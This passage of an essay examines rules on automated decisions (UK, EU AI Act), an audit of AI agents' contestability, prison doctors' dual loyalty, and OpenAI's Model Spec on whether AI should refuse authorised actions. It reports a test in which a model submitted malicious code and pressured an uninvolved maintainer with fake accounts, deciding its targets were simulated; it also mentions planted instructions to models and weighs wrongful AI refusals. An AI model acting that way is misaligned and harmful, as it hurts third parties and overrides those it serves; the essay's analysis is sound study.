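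Britain has moved the other way. Since February 2026, when the main changes to automated decisions in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect, organisations may let a computer make most decisions that significantly affect a person, as long as they tell her and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply when a decision had no "meaningful human involvement", and the experiments on deference suggest that human involvement can easily fall short of that. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act replaced a general ban, which had exceptions, with a system that relies mostly on people to complain, so the system's value depends on how many know they can.

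The police have more freedom because a separate EU directive governs their use of data, and it contains no general right to object. The directive forbids fully automated decisions that seriously harm someone, unless a law authorises them and gives that person at least a right to human intervention. British police can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable.

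### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulates others as "high-risk", including many in education, policing, border control and public benefits. The bans have applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them, so someone facing such a system in December 2026 doesn't yet have most of the protection those duties would provide.

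| Rule | Start date | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| No inferring people's emotions at school or work | 2 February 2025 | Medical or safety reasons |
| No predicting that someone will offend purely from profiling or personality | 2 February 2025 | Tools that support a human assessment resting on facts linked to a crime |
| No live biometric identification by police in public places | 2 February 2025 | Searches for missing people and certain victims, serious and imminent threats, suspects in listed serious crimes |
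| Human oversight of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products) | National or EU law can waive one of the checks for police and border agencies |
| Right to an explanation of a decision that relies on a high-risk system | 2 August 2026 | Cases where other laws restrict it |

The Commission's guidelines limit the ban on emotion recognition to systems that use biometric data, such as facial images or voice recordings. The ban would stop a school from using a webcam to judge whether a pupil is bored, but it would not cover software that scans her messages for signs of distress.

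Police may use live facial recognition only if a national law permits it and, except in urgent cases, a court or independent authority has approved the use beforehand. They also may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. This is a good rule, and officers would benefit from a visible reminder of it when deciding whether to believe someone who says "that isn't me."

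The oversight duties come closer than most laws to requiring the conditions for real review. The people in charge must have the competence, training and authority they need, be aware that people tend to over-rely on the machine, and be able to disregard its output or stop it. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, at least two people must separately verify it. But if lawmakers consider this check disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match is most likely to lead to detention.

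The right to an explanation appears to have started on time, because it is in a different part of the Act from the duties that the EU postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those were also postponed, so a person who invokes it before December 2027 may have to argue about whether it applies yet. It would entitle her to learn what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. This would help with an appeal, but the right doesn't oblige anyone to change the outcome.

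The Act probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt or MiDAS, because it is not meant for programs that only carry out rules written by people, and neither system did much more than that. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply whether or not a system counts as AI, a distinction that someone who has lost wages to a bad formula has little reason to care about.

### When an AI agent acts on somebody else

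AI agents can carry out a series of steps, such as editing files or changing a booking, without anybody approving each one. To find out how much outsiders can learn about the controls on these systems, Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents released since 2020 and recorded which functions each one made clearly visible. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the other 17 were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

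| What the document clearly showed | Documents (of 63) |
|---|---|
| The tools the agent uses to act | 40 |
| A record of what it did | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A pause or check before a consequential step | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effect | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge the action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo found only one document that described a clear way to challenge an agent's action. It was a general framework for designing AI that people can contest, and it didn't describe a working agent. Another 28 documents covered the subject partially, for example by describing a feedback form without indicating that anyone would review the responses. Almost half the documents acknowledged that agents affect third parties, but few of these described notifying those people or giving them a way to object.

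Suppose a man asks an airline's AI agent to change a booking he shares with his sister, and the agent cancels her seat. The airline may have a perfect log of every step, but his sister can't see it. She may not know that software was involved, so she doesn't know what to dispute or with whom. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each consequential action a reference number that affected people can quote, naming the organisation responsible for reviewing it, and letting people complain without an account on the system. They don't think more logging would solve the problem, since fuller logs also expose more private information.

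The audit covers only what is published, so it can't establish which controls exist or whether they work. An airline may have a good complaints department that no research paper mentions. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents that described agents in detail rather than a representative sample, and one person did the main coding. But publishing a way to challenge decisions matters more than publishing most other controls, because the sister can't use a complaints procedure she has no way of finding, while a safety check can protect her even if it isn't publicised.

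## Should an AI system ever refuse an authorised action because the person objects?

Prison doctors and nurses may receive orders to treat a prisoner who has refused treatment. The medical profession has had international rules about this since at least 1975, and they are a useful precedent for deciding whether software should ever refuse.

The problem is usually called "dual loyalty", a conflict between a health worker's duty to a patient and her obligations to someone else, such as the prison that pays her. *A Narrative Review of Dual Loyalty Conflicts in Custodial Settings* (2025) describes a hospital doctor trying to examine a distressed patient in ankle shackles. The officer on guard cites security and refuses the doctor's request to remove them, so the doctor records an incomplete examination. That afternoon a prison administrator calls to ask when the patient can leave, and a hospital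 administrator who is short of beds asks whether the patient could return to the jail's infirmary sooner. The officer and both administrators each want something other than good care for the patient, though none of them has ordered the doctor to do anything outrageous.

Glowa-Kollisch and colleagues (2015) gave health staff in New York City's jails six scenarios of this kind and asked them to say anonymously whether they had faced anything similar. The answers raised concerns about how often staff are pressured to put security ahead of their patients.

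### The hunger striker and the doctor

The World Medical Association, an international body for the profession, holds in its *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991, revised 2017) that a prison doctor's primary obligation is to the individual patient, as it would be anywhere else. The doctor may not force-feed a mentally competent hunger striker who has made an informed and voluntary refusal, or tell or help anyone else to do so, even if the hunger striker will die. In a statement on an earlier revision, *WMA condemns all forced feeding*, the association said that the final decision to intervene must lie with the physician.

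Before the doctor can rely on his refusal, she must assess his capacity and make sure he understands what fasting will do to him. She must talk to him in private, because the authorities, other prisoners or his family could be pressuring him. Every day she should ask whether he wants to continue, and what he wants her to do once he can no longer communicate. If he has lost capacity and left no instructions, she decides in his best interests. In rare cases, she may override instructions that she thinks he gave under duress. But if he recovers and still wants to fast, she should respect that.

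The Declaration doesn't allow a doctor to feed a hunger striker against his will, even if she can't in good conscience let him starve. She must make her objection clear at the outset and refer him to a colleague who will respect his refusal.

Governments have taken a different view, and the European Court of Human Rights has supported them. According to *The Role of Doctors in Hunger Strikes* (2017), the court has held that force-feeding to save a life is compatible with the state's duty of protection. A prison controls nearly everything about a prisoner's life, and the same court found the United Kingdom at fault when Christopher Edwards's cellmate killed him. A government could reasonably argue that if it is responsible for a death like that, it should not have to stand by while a hunger striker dies over several weeks.

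One answer is that Edwards didn't choose to die. Another is that hunger strikes are usually protests by people with few other ways to make demands, often against the authority that would feed them. Force-feeding ends the protest as well as the danger, so the authority has a motive to use it that is unrelated to the prisoner's health.

The court's ruling and the Declaration are compatible up to a point. Even if a state is allowed to force-feed someone, it still needs somebody willing to insert the tube. At Guantánamo Bay, the American military detention centre in Cuba, a Navy nurse refused to force-feed a detainee because it violated his professional ethics. In *Dual Loyalty in Prison*, Physicians for Human Rights, a campaign group that defended him, calls his refusal "unprecedented", which is a little discouraging because it implies that other staff had gone along with the feeding.

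### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The rules described here come from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* for those updates list small edits but no change to these rules.

OpenAI ranks instructions by their source. The top rank, "root", consists of fixed rules that nobody can override. The lower ranks are, in order, rules that OpenAI can vary, instructions from the developer who built the product, instructions from the user, and defaults that context can change. An outsider has no rank but can still affect what the model does.

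| Situation | What OpenAI tells the model to do |
|---|---|
| An instruction is unclear | Consider what the people involved would plausibly want, including third parties |
| There are several ways to do the job | Favour one that causes little disruption, to non-users as well as users, and is easy to reverse |
| An outsider says "stop" in an email, a document or a recording | Treat it as information, unless a principal has given it authority |
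| The instruction is to help with something illegal | Refuse |
| The instruction is clear and no rule forbids it | Follow it, though the model may politely push back if it conflicts with established principles |

The rule about outsiders who say "stop" is reasonable because people hide instructions for AI models in web pages and emails. One of OpenAI's examples is a spam comment containing a note to language models that it is "definitely not spam".

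But the same rule also lets a principal give some authority to the person affected. A care home could tell its robot, "If a resident asks you to stop, stop and fetch a carer." The robot would then have to stop when a resident objected, because the home had told it to. The home needs only one sentence to do this, so if it leaves the instruction out, a resident or an inspector can fairly ask why.

Under the Declaration of Malta, a prison doctor's first obligation is to her patient, whoever employs her, whereas OpenAI's models must put the ranked instructions first. OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee who may raise concerns but respects the user's final decision. It also forbids its models to enforce law or morality, for example by reporting wrongdoing on their own initiative. A nurse who worked on these terms could protest against force-feeding but would then have to do it,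 unless one of the fixed rules prohibited it.

OpenAI also commits to the principle that nobody should ever use its models to facilitate certain severe harms, including torture, persecution and mass surveillance. The list doesn't define these terms, and most of the hard cases depend on how they are defined. The World Medical Association calls forced feeding inhuman and degrading, but governments that practise it presumably don't regard it as torture. London's police scan millions of faces a year with live facial recognition, which some people would call mass surveillance. A model that had to decide whether it was would be taking sides in a current political dispute.

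AI companies can also refuse, not just their models. OpenAI has separate usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with its products. It uses automated monitoring to look for violations, and after human review it may refer a case to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Usage policies can ban a whole line of business, which is a better way to stop it than relying on a model to refuse each time. Their weakness is that the people they protect aren't the customers, so a pupil who thinks her school is breaking a developer's policy would first have to find out which developer's model is reading her messages.

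Oxevision doesn't take instructions in words, so none of this would make it turn itself off. Its maker can build limits into it or refuse to sell it for some purposes, and staff can refuse to use it.

### Do models act on what they know about outsiders?

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, is a target, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet it. In March 2026 it released a set of test scenarios covering as many of the rules as possible, with a few examples of each, and reported that its newer models do better than its older ones. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) attributes a small part of this improvement to judging older models by more recent rules. Even a perfect score would show only that a model gives outsiders as much weight as OpenAI wants it to.

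Other tests are less encouraging. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, to accept it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), which ran the test, reported that the attempt did no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then studied the model in simulated repeats of the test. The model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

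This matters for both sides of the argument about refusal. A model can evidently answer correctly that somebody will get hurt and then act as if it hadn't, so a developer can't check its models' regard for outsiders just by asking. And if a model can reason its way to the false conclusion that its victims aren't real, it might also conclude that a frightened patient who objects doesn't really mean it.

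The evidence is indirect, though, because the model was doing a hacking exercise and no one was objecting to what it did. A more relevant experiment would give models orders from an imaginary care home or police force, and vary whether the order was lawful and whether the person affected objected. The researchers would need to count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful obedience, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

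### The case for refusing

Institutions sometimes authorise things they shouldn't. When Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts, a member of staff became a whistleblower, but the program that calculated the debts had no way to object.

An institution that replaces its staff with software loses the people who might have balked. Suppose a prison needs 20 nurses to force-feed its hunger strikers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is

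1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The prison can replace an officer who refuses, but it will have to explain why to her, and perhaps to a newspaper. If 20 copies of one AI model do the work instead, they will probably all react in the same way. If each copy has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses therefore stays close to 5%.

The numbers overstate how likely people are to refuse. Nurses are influenced by one another and by their superiors, and if the Guantánamo refusal was unprecedented, a 5% refusal rate is far too high. But people also hold back when forcing a patient would be very difficult, and machines can remove that difficulty.

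A refusal by software also needn't be final. If a model refuses to keep a resident locked in her room, the care home can send a carer to do it. The carer will see the resident's face, hear what she says and have to put his own name in the record. He may decide that the model was wrong to refuse, which is acceptable because the decision is back with a person who can refuse. This works only if the home still employs enough carers, and a home that bought the system to save on night staff may not.

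### The case against

An AI model often lacks the information to tell a bad order from a good one. OpenAI points out that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely has full information about the user's situation or the safeguards that exist elsewhere. Greater intelligence doesn't entirely solve this. A model controlling a door may detect an old woman pushing at it every evening, but have no access to the court order authorising her confinement or any record that she was nearly killed on the road outside.

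Even if a model is fairly accurate, most of the orders it refuses could be lawful. Suppose it receives 100,000 orders, of which 100 are unlawful, and refuses 90% of the unlawful orders and 2% of the lawful ones. It would then refuse 90 unlawful orders and 1,998 lawful ones.

| | Unlawful orders | Lawful orders |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 99,900 |
| Refused | 90 | 1,998 |

Only about 4% of the AI system's refusals are right. Many of the wrong ones leave a patient without care she needed or let a dangerous man walk away. And because thousands of institutions may use the same model, one mistake may affect all of them on the same day.

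The result depends heavily on the institution. If one order in ten were unlawful, as might happen in an agency running something like Robodebt, about 83% of the same model's refusals would be right. But such an agency is unlikely to choose a model that refuses, so if refusals are worth having, the developer or the law will have to require them.

A person's objection does little to show whether an order is unlawful. If objecting were enough to stop a police system, anyone facing arrest could stop it by objecting, including the people the police most need to catch. Hunger strikers show that they are serious by going without food for weeks, and a doctor questions them daily, whereas saying "I object" to a camera takes a second. The objection may still be sincere, but it can't be enough to stop a lawful arrest.

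The remaining argument is about who should decide. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey, based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In a democracy, voters and the people they elect are supposed to settle how far police and hospitals may go. They can also reverse a decision without a machine refusing to carry it out. When San Francisco's supervisors approved lethal robots in 2022, a public outcry made them back down within about a week.

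This is the strongest argument against refusal, but it has limits. San Francisco's residents could complain to their elected supervisors, but children and many prisoners can't vote, and a patient on a locked ward has trouble getting a nurse to turn off a camera, let alone getting a law changed. These people most need somebody inside the institution to say no. OpenAI also already makes a moral decision for everyone when it forbids its models to help with torture, and it is right to do so. Training models to obey every lawful order is a moral decision too. A company can't avoid deciding whether and when its models will refuse, but it can publish a short list of refusals and let people argue about it.

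Medicine supports that approach. The Navy nurse appealed to his profession's ethics, not just a private feeling that the order was wrong. International rules against force-feeding competent prisoners had been in print for decades, and his superiors could have predicted his refusal by reading them. Doctors who follow the Declaration of Malta have also examined the patient and spoken to him alone, and they answer to a professional regulator. A model that has done none of this has much less reason to put its own judgment above an order, but it could still follow a published rule.

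### Refusing only what is clearly illegal

The most obvious candidate for such a rule is that the system must obey the law. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed "law-following AI", which would be loyal to its principals but refuse to break the law for them, particularly in high-stakes work such as government. This largely answers the complaint about democracy, because elected bodies make most of the law the system would follow. It would also stop an official from using the system to do something plainly illegal when they could no longer find a person to do it.

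A rule that an AI system should refuse only clearly illegal actions would do less for people whose treatment is in a legal grey area. A model that refused on 1 June 2026 to help confine a contented care home resident without authorisation would have been applying the law correctly, but it would have been out of date the next day, when the UK Supreme Court overruled *Cheshire West*. Robodebt was unlawful from the start, but the Australian government didn't concede this until 2019, and the tribunal decisions that would have warned a model were unpublished, so the rule might well have let the scheme run.

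Some lawful orders are cruel. In a country that permits force-feeding, a law-following model would help to do it, even though the medical profession forbids doctors to take part. One way to close this gap is to hold software to the professional rules that bind the people it replaces. If doctors may not force-feed a competent prisoner, a prison shouldn't be able to avoid that rule by using a machine instead. This would add very few refusals, all of them predictable, and the model wouldn't need moral opinions of its own. It wouldn't help where no profession has written rules, which is roughly the position of the drone pilots in Florida's schools.

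### Asking somebody else first

Most objections don't call for a refusal, but many justify a second check, and a system can pause and call a person. In the example with 100,000 orders, refusing all 2,088 doubtful ones meant failing to carry out 1,998 lawful orders. If the model instead referred the doubtful orders to a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each, the checks would take about 350 hours in total. That is a modest amount of time to spend catching 90 unlawful acts, provided the reviewer has the power to cancel the order and isn't the person who gave it.

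The model can refer a case on much weaker grounds than it needs to refuse one, because a mistaken referral usually wastes only a few minutes. An objection far too weak to justify refusing an order could still justify asking whether a clinician knows about it. Even a few minutes is too long in some emergencies, such as a fire or a shooting, so somebody has to settle the rule for those in advance.

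It also isn't always obvious what a system should do while it waits. OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction if two of the fixed rules conflict. Inaction works well for a robot holding a wet flannel, since it leaves the resident alone. But an automatic lock that does nothing keeps her shut in, and a camera left as it is keeps filming. A designer who wants an objection to count has to decide, for each device, which state leaves the person alone and how long the device may stay out of that state before somebody comes.
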